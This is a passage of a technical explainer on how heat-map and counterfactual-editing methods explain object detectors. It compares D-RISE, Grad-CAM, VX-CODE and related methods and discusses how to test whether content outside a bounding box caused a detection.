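The search picks the smudge, which brings the total to 1.2. Adding the keyboard would raise the total to 1.7, while adding the lamp would leave it unchanged, so the search picks the keyboard next. The method can therefore find a region outside the box, even one that has no effect on its own.

The final heat map can hide this. A region's heat is the previous region's heat minus the change in the total. If the smudge starts at 0, the keyboard gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The lamp doesn't change the total, so it also gets −0.5 and looks the same as the keyboard in the heat map, even though the ranking separates them.

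With 100 regions, the search tests 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 sets, close to the number of masks in D-RISE. But each set requires two images, one with the set visible and one with it hidden, and the search must be repeated for every detection. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of sets.

Chen and colleagues also used the search to study errors. They set the target to the true box and class of an object that Grounding DINO had mislabelled, and tested whether revealing only some regions would correct the label. This worked for 69.7 per cent of mislabelled COCO objects, compared with 50.3 per cent when they revealed regions in the order given by D-RISE. For missed objects, the figures were 41.3 and 26.9 per cent. In the examples they show, the regions that had to stay hidden were often in the background around the object.

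This suggests that surroundings cause some of Grounding DINO's errors, but the percentages do not measure how many. Grad-CAM's maps for this detector were poor, and their hottest point fell on the object in only 17.5 per cent of correct detections. Revealing regions in Grad-CAM's order still corrected 38.4 per cent of the wrong labels, so hiding almost any part of an image may correct some errors. The hidden regions could also lie inside the object's box rather than around it.

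For each detection, *Out-of-the-box* (2025) found a minimal set of pixels that was enough to produce it, which gives a rough idea of how often such sets extend outside the box. The set included pixels outside the box for 62.4 per cent of detections by YOLO, 63.3 per cent by RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector, and 74.6 per cent by Faster R-CNN. It lay entirely outside the box for 0.9 per cent of YOLO's detections and 6.7 per cent of RT-DETR's.

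The researchers conclude that the detectors rely on context. But a set counts as extending outside the box even if only one of its pixels does, and a detector may need a thin strip of background just to locate the object's edge. Another sufficient set may also lie entirely inside the box.

### What counts as the detection?

The methods also differ in what they explain:

| Method | What it explains |
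|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, DetGrad-CAM | Class score |
| ODAM, ODSmoothGrad | Class score, or one edge of the box |
| L-CRP | Class score |
| D-RISE | Match to a target in box, class and, where available, objectness |
| Visual Precision Search | IoU with a target box × class score |

Suppose a plate beside a cup makes the detector draw the cup's box too wide, without changing the class score. A map of the class score will not show the plate's influence, but a map for the position of the box edge nearest the plate may. D-RISE and Visual Precision Search can also show it, because hiding the plate makes the box narrower and reduces its IoU with the original. But both methods combine position and class in one number, so their maps do not show whether the plate affected the position or the class.

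D-RISE's similarity score can also fail to reflect a change in confidence. Suppose an elephant reduces a cup's class probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and the probabilities of all other classes stay at zero. The cosine similarity is 1 in both cases because the proportions have not changed. D-RISE does not use objectness with Faster R-CNN, so the similarity stays the same if the list of probabilities leaves out "background" and the detector still outputs the candidate. Visual Precision Search uses the class score itself, so its score would reflect the drop.

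If the cup detection disappears altogether, gradient methods have no final detection to start from. D-RISE can still use the original cup detection as its target. Masks that hide the elephant may bring the detection back and so receive high weights. The elephant would then get a lower saliency score than an irrelevant stretch of wall.

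## Why can a heat map miss the cause of a detection?

Suppose an elephant on one side of a living room makes a detector miss a cup on the other. A heat map for the cup may highlight its rim and handle but not the elephant, even if the heat-map method works as intended. This can happen for several reasons, most of which have at least a partial remedy.

### Heat on late layers

Many heat-map methods compute a coarse map deep inside the network and stretch it to the size of the image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced the forerunner of Grad-CAM, treats stretching the map as enough to find the image regions that matter most for a class. This assumes that the features at each position in the map describe the matching part of the image.

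The features at one position usually describe much more of the image than the patch the heat map colours for it. To explain DETR, Zhao and Chan used features from the last stage of its ResNet-50 backbone. Each position there corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, but its receptive field is 483 pixels wide and contains about 233,000. When the map is stretched over the image, the heat for each position therefore covers less than half a per cent of the pixels that could have contributed. Pixels near the middle of the receptive field have most of the influence, so the error is usually smaller than this suggests.

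*FAME* (2026) examines the same problem in image classifiers and face recognition. In a ResNet-101 classifier, positions in the feature map depended on image regions of different sizes. In two deep face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the feature map depended on the centre of the face, so heat at the top of a stretched map could come from the nose. The experiments did not include detectors, but many detectors use similar networks as backbones.

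A map computed at one layer can still show how information moves after that layer. DETR's attention comes after its backbone, so a gradient map on the backbone's features can show that a position across the room affected the cup's detection, but it can't show mixing inside the backbone. ODSmoothGrad and D-RISE avoid this problem because they work on the image itself.

### Content that lowers the score

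Grad-CAM, DetGrad-CAM and ODAM set negative values to zero because they are meant to show what supports a detection. Suppose the cup adds 0.5 to its own score, the table adds 0.1, the wall adds nothing and the elephant subtracts 0.3. Once the negative value is set to zero, the elephant looks the same as the wall on the heat map, even though it lowered the score from 0.6 to 0.3.

One remedy is to include negative evidence in the heat map as well as positive. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) contrasts a method that discards negative evidence with layer-wise relevance propagation (the basis of L-CRP), which keeps evidence both for and against a class. However, Dreyer and colleagues' context score counts only positive relevance, so it measures how much the surroundings support a detection and leaves out any weakening effect they have.

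D-RISE gives such a region less heat than an irrelevant one. But Petsiuk and colleagues colour their maps from blue for low importance to red for high, so the elephant would be the bluest part of the image, and most people would conclude that it had no effect.

Subtracting the heat that an irrelevant region would get makes these maps easier to read. In the earlier example, the sink, tap and wall had totals of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 leaves 1.4 for the sink, 0.4 for the tap and 0 for the wall, and a region that lowered the score would get a negative value. The amount to subtract is the average weight of all the masks times the number of masks that show a region, so we can calculate it without knowing in advance which regions are irrelevant.

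### Missed objects

A gradient method needs a number to start from, and a missed object has no final score. An engineer could use an internal candidate's score instead, but would have to choose from hundreds or thousands of candidates. There may also be no usable box, as Zlotnikov and colleagues often found on unsuitable backgrounds.

D-RISE can still produce a map, as it did for the missed backpack. Petsiuk and colleagues add that a map with no relevant regions would suggest that the detector never learned the necessary features.

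Heat on the object can be misleading if the cause is elsewhere in the image. Suppose the similarity to the missed "cup" target is 0.8 when the cup is visible and the elephant is not, 0.1 when both are visible, and 0 whenever the cup is hidden. If each combination of cup, elephant and wall occurs once as a mask, adding up the similarities for the masks that show each region gives 1.8 for the cup, 0.9 for the wall and 0.2 for the elephant. The elephant causes the miss but is the coldest region on the map. The heat on the cup shows that the detector can recognise it when part of the image is hidden.

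### Boxes that depend on other boxes

A detection can also disappear because another box changed. In the earlier example of two people standing close together, NMS deleted box C although C's score had not changed. A map of C's score would be the same whether or not NMS deleted C, so even a perfect map could not explain why C disappeared.

D-RISE also misses the effect of NMS, because it compares the target with the detector's proposals before NMS. Comparing the target with the final detections instead would include that effect.

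Zhao and Chan use heat maps to change which boxes NMS deletes. If two boxes overlap heavily but their heat maps have a correlation of 0.2 or less, NMS keeps both, since the boxes probably show different objects. If two boxes overlap less but their maps have a correlation above 0.8, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate. On photographs of crowds, this raised AP from 87.8 to 89.3 for FCOS, a one-stage detector, and from 86.9 to 88.1 for Faster R-CNN.

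This should reduce wrongful deletions in crowds, but it also lets boxes affect each other in a new way. Ordinary NMS can delete a box only if it overlaps another one enough. Here, a box could be deleted because its heat map resembles that of a box it barely overlaps. A misleading map could therefore cause a missed object as well as fail to explain one.

### Joint and redundant contributions

A heat map gives each region one number, but a region's effect often depends on which other regions are visible. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to reduce these effects to a single number. It treats the regions as players who join a team one at a time, and averages how much the score rises when a given region joins, over all possible orders. The formula that Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, use is equivalent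 to

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

Here n is the number of regions, f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain region i.

Two regions can be revealed in only two orders. Suppose the score is 0 with everything hidden, 0.5 with only the object visible, 0.1 with only the context visible and 0.9 with both. The object raises the score by 0.5 if it is revealed first and by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The context adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.4 if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.25.

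The interaction is the joint contribution minus the two separate ones: 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3. The Shapley values split it equally, adding 0.15 to each region. A reader who sees 0.25 for the context on a heat map therefore can't tell that the context adds 0.1 by itself and 0.4 when the object is present.

Contributions can also be redundant. Suppose the score is 0.9 with only the object, 0.8 with only the context and 0.9 with both. Hiding the context leaves the score at 0.9, so a test that hides one region at a time would show no effect from the context. Yet the detector might report the object with a score of 0.8 in a photograph that shows only its usual surroundings.

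The table compares these two cases with one in which the regions contribute independently.

| | Object alone | Context alone | Both | Shapley value, object | Shapley value, context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Redundant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same Shapley values, so their heat maps would be identical. But deleting the context would leave the score at 0.9 in the redundant case and lower it to 0.5 in the independent one. A map with one number per region can't distinguish these cases unless it also reports interactions.

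Yamauchi and colleagues claim that earlier methods capture only individual contributions. This seems too strong for D-RISE, whose masks hide many regions at once. In all three cases above, the average similarity when a region is visible minus the average when it is hidden equals that region's Shapley value. So D-RISE's maps include joint effects, but mix them with individual ones.

### Tests that favour heat inside the box

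Researchers usually choose between methods by testing the maps, and some tests favour maps that leave out context. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's hottest point lies within the object's labelled box or outline. An energy-based version measures the share of the map's total heat in that area.

A correct heat map fails the pointing game if the detector relied mainly on context. A map that just colours in the detection's own box would pass almost every time the box is right, though it contains no information about how the detector works. Petsiuk and colleagues note that such tests assume the detector uses only the object, and Yamauchi and colleagues give a similar warning.

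The pointing game helps identify maps that highlight every object of a class instead of the one in question. But its ranking of explanation methods can change with the detector. In Zhao and Chan's test with FCOS, the hottest point was inside the box for 91.9 per cent of ODAM's maps and 82.6 per cent of D-RISE's. In Yamauchi and colleagues' test with DETR, the figures were 60.2 per cent for ODAM and 88.9 per cent for D-RISE.

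### Insertion and deletion

Two other tests check the map against the detector's output instead of the object's position. The insertion test starts with an empty image, adds pixels from hottest to coldest, and measures after each step how closely the detector's output matches the original detection. With a good map, the match improves quickly, so the area under the curve is large. The deletion test starts with the full image and removes the hottest pixels first, so with a good map the match drops quickly and the area is small.

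These tests can reward a map for showing context. For example, suppose we add a wall that has no effect to the joint case from the table. If a map ranks the regions as object, context, wall, the scores in the insertion test are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.77. If it ranks the wall above the context, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.63.

In the redundant case, the insertion test cannot distinguish the two rankings because the score is 0.9 as soon as the object appears. The deletion test can, because removing the object, then the context, then the wall gives scores of 0.8, 0 and 0, while removing the wall before the context gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.

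The tests can disagree, as they did for the detector that Zhao and Chan trained to produce more distinct maps. Slightly less of the heat on objects fell on the wrong ones (34.1 per cent, down from 34.8), but the insertion and deletion scores both got worse. Insertion fell from 50.3 to 46.7, and deletion rose from 72.7 to 74.5.

Insertion and deletion tests use partly empty images, which are unlike anything in the training set, so the detector may respond to the missing parts as well as to the visible ones. The tests also use only the order in which a map ranks the regions. If the elephant lowers the cup's score, a map can at best rank the elephant last, and its test result doesn't improve if it also identifies the elephant as the cause.

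### Sanity checks

A heat map may not depend on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods for classifiers produce maps that are independent of both the model and its training data. They compare such maps to edge detection, which traces outlines in any photograph without training. People may find such a map convincing simply because it follows the shape of the object.

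In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply that the tasks in these tests may have caused some of the failures. Two gradient methods had failed the original tests, but they passed when the test images combined several objects or parts of objects.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the checks to Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, the newest of the three. It tested two gradient methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, on each detector. Each method was run with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the heat maps from noisy copies of the image, giving 12 combinations of detector and method.

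In the first check, they replaced a growing share of the detector's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layers. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the detector learned. They compared the maps with a measure of structural similarity, and also judged them by eye on six criteria. A method earned points if the map from the random detector

- did not just trace edges;
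- did not highlight only the object in question;
- highlighted more than one object;
- had a different texture from the original map;
- had no artefacts, such as a checkerboard pattern;
- had a different range of values.

EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5 because its maps still traced edges. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation. Its guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern that remained after all the weights were randomized.

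Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Three detectors, four closely related methods and 15 images are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and they acknowledge that the sample was small. The results are also hard to summarise as passes and failures, because they write in one place that every method passed this check and in another that Faster R-CNN failed it.

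In the second check, they trained an SSD detector on images of marine debris with random labels and inaccurate boxes, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained detector. All the methods passed, although some pairs of maps differed only in texture and intensity. Peak intensities in the examples were more than a trillion times higher for one detector than for the other. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 for display, so readers who ignore the scale will miss this difference.

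One of the six criteria repeats the assumption behind the pointing game. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that a map should focus on the object inside the box unless context or background has fooled the detector. But a detector that uses a tap to find a sink has not been fooled, and a correct map would show the tap.

A method can pass a sanity check and still produce maps that miss the cause of a particular detection. D-RISE also passed one, since its maps became unintelligible when Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the detector's weights. This result shows only that the maps depend on what the detector learned.

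### How VX-CODE searches for combinations

VX-CODE, a method from Yamauchi and colleagues' 2024 paper (revised in May 2026), looks for regions that matter in combination. It divides the image into a grid of patches, from 8 by 8 for large objects to 24 by 24 for very small ones. Its score f is D-RISE's similarity with the objectness term removed, which leaves IoU × cosine similarity.

The insertion version starts with a black image and repeatedly adds the patch that raises f most when combined with the patches already added. The deletion version starts with the full image and removes the patches whose loss lowers f most. Either version can also choose two or three patches at a time, which helps because a single patch on a black image rarely changes the score much. In one example, the search missed a mug's rim and handle when it added one patch at a time, but found them early when it added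 two at a time.

Yamauchi and colleagues show that the score of a set of patches equals the sum of the patches' separate contributions and their interactions, so choosing the set with the highest score takes both into account. Their method does not calculate full Shapley values, and they say they do not aim to approximate them. They describe the insertion version as essentially similar to Chen and colleagues' Visual Precision Search.

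The first patch gets a heat of 1. In the insertion version, each later patch gets 1 minus the score just before the search added it. In the deletion version, each later patch gets the score just before the search removed it. The heat for the joint and redundant cases, with an irrelevant wall added, is as follows.

| | Object | Context | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, insertion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
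| Joint, deletion | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Redundant, insertion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Redundant, deletion | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The insertion map shows context that works jointly with the object but omits redundant context, and the deletion map does roughly the reverse, so it is safer to look at both. In one of Yamauchi and colleagues' examples, the insertion map for a surfboard included the surrounding sea, while the deletion map showed only the surfboard.

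VX-CODE can also give more weight to the class or the position of the box by raising the two factors of f to different powers. The map for the surfboard included the sea outside the box when almost all the weight was on the class, and showed the board's two ends when it was on the position.

When this weighting gave the class almost all the weight, a map for one apple also showed heat on other apples. If the IoU is raised to the power of 0.01, even a box with an IoU of 0.01 gets a position score of 0.01^0.01 ≈ 0.95. A detection of a neighbouring apple can then count as a detection of the target, so heat on the neighbour does not show that it affected the original detection.

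### A marker, a sky and a rider

To test VX-CODE on detections with a known cause, Yamauchi and colleagues trained DETR on images with a square marker just outside the top-right corner of each object's box. These images made up about 70 per cent of the training set and covered seven classes, such as dogs and buses. The other 30 per cent contained unlabelled objects of the same classes, which the detector learned to treat as background. The detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 83.4 on test images with markers and 34.7 on those without.

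In the aeroplane example, VX-CODE highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker. D-RISE highlighted only the marker, and SSGrad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that retains information about position, highlighted almost the whole box. Across 50 aeroplane detections, the insertion score was 0.89 for VX-CODE and 0.68 for D-RISE.

D-RISE did slightly better in the deletion test (0.014 against 0.034, where lower is better). This makes sense if the detector needed both the aeroplane and the marker, because removing the marker alone would then stop the detection. A map that shows only the marker can therefore do well in the deletion test, but it needs to show both to do well in the insertion test.

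This is good evidence that VX-CODE can find a cause that lies outside the box and acts jointly with the object. However, Yamauchi and colleagues do not report how often its maps included the marker, and the marker was always close to the box.

They also examined ordinary errors. In one photograph, a detector labelled a dog "bird", and VX-CODE highlighted both the dog and the sky. They attribute the label to the sky, which often appears in training images of birds. In another, the detector drew too large a box around a bicycle, and VX-CODE highlighted parts of the rider, including the face and legs. Other methods highlighted mainly the animal's body or parts of the rider, or produced noisy maps.

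The explanation of the dog's label is plausible, but they did not replace the sky and check whether the label changed. The map shows that patches of dog and sky together were enough to produce "bird", but the detector might still have reported "bird" against a lawn. Some of the sky may also have been inside the box, so the sky isn't clearly a non-local cause. The rider is even less clearly one, because the oversized box included some of the rider's pixels.

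### What do VX-CODE's scores measure?

Yamauchi and colleagues tested heat maps for 200 DETR detections on COCO with a wrong class and 200 with a badly placed box. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Wrong class, insertion | Wrong class, deletion | Misplaced box, insertion | Misplaced box, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.463 | 0.286 | 0.453 | 0.298 |
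| ODAM | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.553 | 0.198 |
| D-RISE | 0.627 | 0.256 | 0.759 | 0.133 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 0.220 | 0.766 | 0.120 |
| VX-CODE, one patch at a time | 0.707 | 0.177 | 0.780 | 0.079 |
| VX-CODE, three at a time | 0.738 | 0.168 | 0.787 | 0.078 |

VX-CODE did best on all four measures, but the comparison favours it. The tests use the same score f that its search is designed to raise or lower at each step. VX-CODE also used its insertion map for the insertion test and its deletion map for the deletion test, whereas the other methods used a single map for both.

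The high scores show that the search finds small sets of patches that reproduce or destroy a detection, as measured by f, but not that these patches caused the error in the full image. The 400 cases also include no missed objects, because VX-CODE takes its target from the detector's final output.

Choosing three patches at a time instead of one improved the insertion score by 0.031 for wrong classes and by only 0.007 for misplaced boxes. VX-CODE therefore had most of its lead over the other methods even when it chose one patch at a time. In another test on 500 correct and incorrect DETR detections, Visual Precision Search had a slightly better insertion score than VX-CODE (0.908 against 0.900) but a worse deletion score (0.088 against 0.058).

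Some evidence does not depend on f. When Yamauchi and colleagues randomised DETR's weights, VX-CODE's maps changed greatly. Their average structural similarity to the originals was 0.14 for insertion and 0.31 for deletion, where 1 means identical. This shows that the maps depend on the detector, but not that they find the right cause.

The method is also slow. Choosing two patches at a time took 768 seconds per detection on an RTX A6000 graphics processor. Two shortcuts reduced this to 96 seconds, but an image with ten detections would still take 16 minutes. D-RISE takes about as long for all the detections in an image as the faster version takes for one, though on different hardware.

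One of the shortcuts considers only pairs among the 30 patches that affect the score most on their own. With 100 patches left, this means testing 435 pairs instead of 4,950, plus 100 single patches. The shortcut hardly changed the average scores in a test on 50 detections, but it could discard two patches that have no effect separately and a large effect together, which is the kind of combination VX-CODE was built to find.

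Another restriction matters more for non-local effects. If a box covers 20 per cent of the image or less, VX-CODE tests only patches whose centres lie within a seventh of the image's width and height from the box. In an image of 1,000 by 700 pixels, that is 143 pixels to each side and 100 above and below. Yamauchi and colleagues justify this by assuming that distant features contribute little to the detection of a small object. When explaining the detection of a cup, the search would therefore never test an elephant across the room.

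## How can one test whether something outside the box caused a detection?

If a heat map highlights a keyboard, the keyboard may have caused the "mouse" detection next to it. To test this, we can remove the keyboard from the photograph, leave the pixels inside the mouse's box unchanged, and run the detector again. Researchers call the edited photograph a counterfactual, because we use it to find out what the detector would have reported if one thing had been different. An edit nearly always changes more than one thing, so most of the work is ruling out side effects.

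### What each edit can establish

| Edit | If the detection changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blank everything outside the box | It needed something outside, or the blank area disturbed it | The pixels in the box are enough |
| Blank the object | The object's own pixels mattered | The surroundings, or the shape of the blank, are enough |
| Remove one other object | That object mattered, or the filling did | That object was not needed |
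| Replace the background | The old background mattered, or the new one disturbed the detector | The old background was not needed |
| Move the object | Its position or surroundings mattered | It did not need its old position or surroundings |

Blanking everything outside the box tests whether the pixels inside it are sufficient for the detection. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels that produces the detection when everything else is hidden. Removing another object from the image tests whether that object is necessary for the detection.

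A pixel can belong to a sufficient set without being necessary for the detection. *Out-of-the-box* tested this by using blur, noise or small shifts to disturb only the part of each sufficient set that lay outside the box. The detection disappeared in 3.3 per cent of cases for YOLO and 0.07 per cent for RT-DETR. When the part inside the box was disturbed instead, it disappeared in 7.8 and 0.10 per cent. These were mild changes, so removing the outside pixels altogether might have had a larger effect.

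To demonstrate a non-local effect, an edit has to leave the whole box untouched, including the background in its corners. That rules out blanking or moving the object, and replacing the background right up to the object's outline.

### Removing one object at a time

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) gives the best-developed example of object removal. It tests an image classifier, which lists the classes in a photograph, and a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, but not a detector.

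They removed one labelled object at a time and filled the hole with an inpainting network, which paints in plausible background. Unlike the grey paint in Nemes and Jordan's experiment, this also removes the object's outline. They enlarged each outline slightly before filling it, and did not remove objects that covered 30 per cent of the image or more, because the network filled large holes poorly.

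For the classifier, they compared two kinds of edited photograph. One lacked the object in question, such as a keyboard. The others still contained the keyboard but lacked one other object. The "keyboard" score should be lower without the keyboard, so they counted a violation whenever

min S(image without another object) < S(image without the keyboard),

where S is the "keyboard" score and the minimum runs over all the other objects they could remove. In one photograph, the score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard in place but the monitors removed.

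Averaged over classes, 34 per cent of cases were violations. For computer mice, the figure was over 90 per cent, although the classifier had an AP of 0.88 for them. Using the minimum score makes the test strict, because a photograph with many objects has more chances to fail. With the average score instead, the figure was 24 per cent. Some violations may also come from traces of the removed object, which would raise the score for the image without it.

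For the segmentation network, they counted how often removing one class changed the IoU of another by more than a set amount. Removing a car changed the road's IoU by more than this amount in 21 per cent of cases and the pavement's in 22 per cent. Some of the changed labels were far from the car. Removing a plant changed its pot's IoU in 50 per cent of cases, which is more reasonable because an empty pot looks like a rubbish bin.

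These changes could have been caused by the missing car or by the patch of artificial road that replaced it. Shetty and colleagues point out that most pairs of classes showed little effect, whereas a general flaw in the inpainting should have affected all of them. This rules out a flaw that affects all classes equally. But a flaw could still affect roads in particular, because cars stand on roads and the filling nearly always borders the road.

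The unedited photographs are more convincing evidence. The network's IoU for roads was 0.86 in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without. For pavements, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. Streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, but after the network was trained on images with objects removed, its scores on car-free streets rose to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for pavements. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore both suggest that the network relies on cars to recognise roads and pavements.

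### Realistic edits for detectors

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* applied two of these edits to a seal detector. Removing the seals eliminated all detections in 36 of 44 photographs. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals rather than on context. The first part of this conclusion follows, but the detector could also rely on context, since a detector that needs both a seal and ice would also detect nothing once the seal is gone.

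To test the second half of the claim, they pasted the seals from each photograph into 15 new settings, including offices and deserts. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 resulting images, and 29 of those 42 used the beach, rocks or winter settings. This is good evidence that the detector did not need the original surroundings to detect most of these seals, although each cut-out kept about 3 pixels of the original background around its edge.

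Other methods search for an edit that changes a network's output. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* describes one for classifiers that edits whole objects or their parts. It notes that earlier methods often changed several things at once, which made it unclear what had caused the new output. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) restrict the edit to a chosen region.

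A search of this kind finds a change that would alter the output, but adversarial patches show that such a change can exist even where the original content had no influence. The search therefore doesn't test whether the original content caused the detection. Shetty and colleagues' design is safer for diagnosing a detection, because their inpainting network had no access to the models they were testing and so could not learn to fool them.

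### Blank regions and revealing shapes

A blank region is unusual input, and *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* shows that it can be misleading, though in image retrieval rather than detection. Ten networks each searched about 845,000 other objects for the closest match to each of about 3,200 objects from COCO. A search succeeded if the match belonged to the same class. The researchers then repeated the searches with everything around the query object greyed out.

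Removing the context made 4 to 52 successful searches fail for every failed search it made succeed, depending on the network. Isolated shapes often matched objects of another class. For example, a bench matched an aeroplane, a frisbee matched a cake, scissors matched a mobile phone, and a toaster matched a remote control.

The ratios exaggerate the damage somewhat, because a network that is usually right has many correct searches that could become wrong and few wrong ones that could become correct. DINOv2-G, for example, was right 88.2 per cent of the time with the full image and 59.3 per cent without context, and its ratio was 16 to 1. The objects in the collection also kept their backgrounds, which put the blanked queries at a disadvantage.

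Accuracy also fell for all ten networks in a separate test, in which the researchers pasted objects into random real scenes instead of filling the surroundings with grey. For eight of the networks, it fell at least as much as with grey. Blurring the surroundings reduced accuracy less for two of the networks, but this difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pixels. Blurring therefore appears to leave some usable context behind, which makes it a poor way to remove a suspected cause.

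A detector could be affected differently, because it learns to separate objects from their backgrounds. But the study gives good reason not to trust a single fill. If a detection disappears against grey, black and several real backgrounds, the missing surroundings are a more likely explanation than any one fill. Small objects need the most caution, because the networks kept on average 80 per cent of their accuracy for the largest third of objects but only 20 per cent for the smallest third.

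Blank regions can also reveal the shape of what they hide. One precaution, described in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), is to enlarge the object's outline slightly and then edit the whole rectangle around it. This removes the outline and some leftover edges, but it also changes more of the background.

### Traces of the edit

Edits can create detections as well as remove them. When Mütze and colleagues put 179 plain grey ovals into street scenes, an open-vocabulary detector reported 162 of them as objects. When they filled the same kind of area with artificial empty background, it reported almost nothing there. A realistic filling is therefore much less likely to create a false detection than a flat shape.

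Image generators may also alter parts of the picture outside the region they were meant to edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, describes a check that aligns the edited image with the original, maps the differences, and tests whether they lie mainly inside the intended region.

A test for non-local effects must leave every pixel inside the box unchanged, because even a faint change there could explain the result. After editing the image, the experimenter can copy the original pixels back into the box and save the image without compression. Subtracting the edited image from the original should then give exactly zero everywhere in the box.

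Control edits measure how much the editing itself affects detections. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) includes a version of each scene in which the generator removes an object and paints the same kind of object back. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a "no-op" control, in which the generator reconstructs the image without an intended change. If a detection changes as often under these controls as it does when the object is removed, the object's absence does not explain the change.

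Someone also has to look at the edited images. In an audit of 141 examples from that second study, about 17 had a wrong edit or a wrong description of it. In the seal study, the generator was supposed to replace seals with boats, but in 24 of 44 photographs it removed the seal and did not add a boat.

### Causes that hide each other

Removing one object at a time misses redundant causes. If a keyboard and a monitor are each enough to make a detector label a smudge "mouse", removing either one alone does not change the label.

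*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a definition of cause by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that handles this case. Roughly, a set of facts is a cause if changing all of them would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held fixed, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. Here the cause is the keyboard and the monitor together.

To find such a pair, we have to remove both objects from the same image. With three suspected objects, there are 8 combinations to test, including the original photograph, since each object can be kept or removed. With ten there are 1,024, so it helps to narrow down the suspects first, for example with VX-CODE.

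Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a table raises a cup's score by 0.2 and a vase on it lowers the score by 0.2, removing both at once leaves the score unchanged. Replacing a whole background can hide effects in the same way, so an unchanged detection does not prove that every part of the background was irrelevant.

### Finding the same detection again

After an edit, the detector produces a new list of boxes, which doesn't show which box corresponds to the old one. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) link two lists through the labelled objects, so that two detections correspond if they match the same labelled dog, for example. This works for correct detections and some errors, but not for a false positive on an empty wall, which matches no labelled object. Theodoridis et al. describe matching detections directly as "not well-defined" and leave it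 for future work.

For a single detection, we can choose a matching rule that fits the question. Yamauchi and colleagues take the candidate with the highest product of IoU and class similarity. This works for testing whether a detection persists, but not for testing why it has the wrong label. If an edit corrects the label from "bird" to "dog", the class similarity drops and the rule may pick a different box. For the second test, it is better to take the candidate with the highest IoU with the original box, whatever its class, and record its scores for both classes.

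Position can also be ambiguous, for instance when two dogs stand close together. Some detectors let us avoid this problem. In Faster R-CNN, we can give the second stage the same candidate box for both images, so any difference in the class scores must come from the features. In a one-stage detector with anchors, we can follow the same anchor, as long as both images have the same size.

Theodoridis and colleagues also compared one detector's results on photographs with and without random noise. The noise mostly made detection worse, as expected, but the detector found some objects in the noisy versions that it had missed in the clean ones. So when a detector finds a missed object after an edit, the edit may not have removed the cause of the miss, because a random disturbance can have the same effect.

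### Why candidates matter as well

When a detection disappears, one can tell how far its score fell only from the candidate boxes. A larger drop suggests a stronger cause.

The candidates also show at which stage a detector lost an object. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined the objects that two detectors missed in COCO. For each object, they checked whether any corrected box was well placed, meaning that it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. If so, they compared the class scores of the well-placed boxes with a threshold of 0.3. If not, they checked whether there had been a well-placed box before the correction. The table shows the results for detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone.

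| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate was on the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The correction moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| All well-placed boxes were classed as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A well-placed box got another class instead | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| NMS deleted a correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

A detector reports nothing whether a candidate is missing or classed as background, so its output alone can't distinguish the two. Misplaced boxes can also mislead about their cause. Miller and colleagues traced most of these errors to the class scores rather than to the step that adjusts the box.

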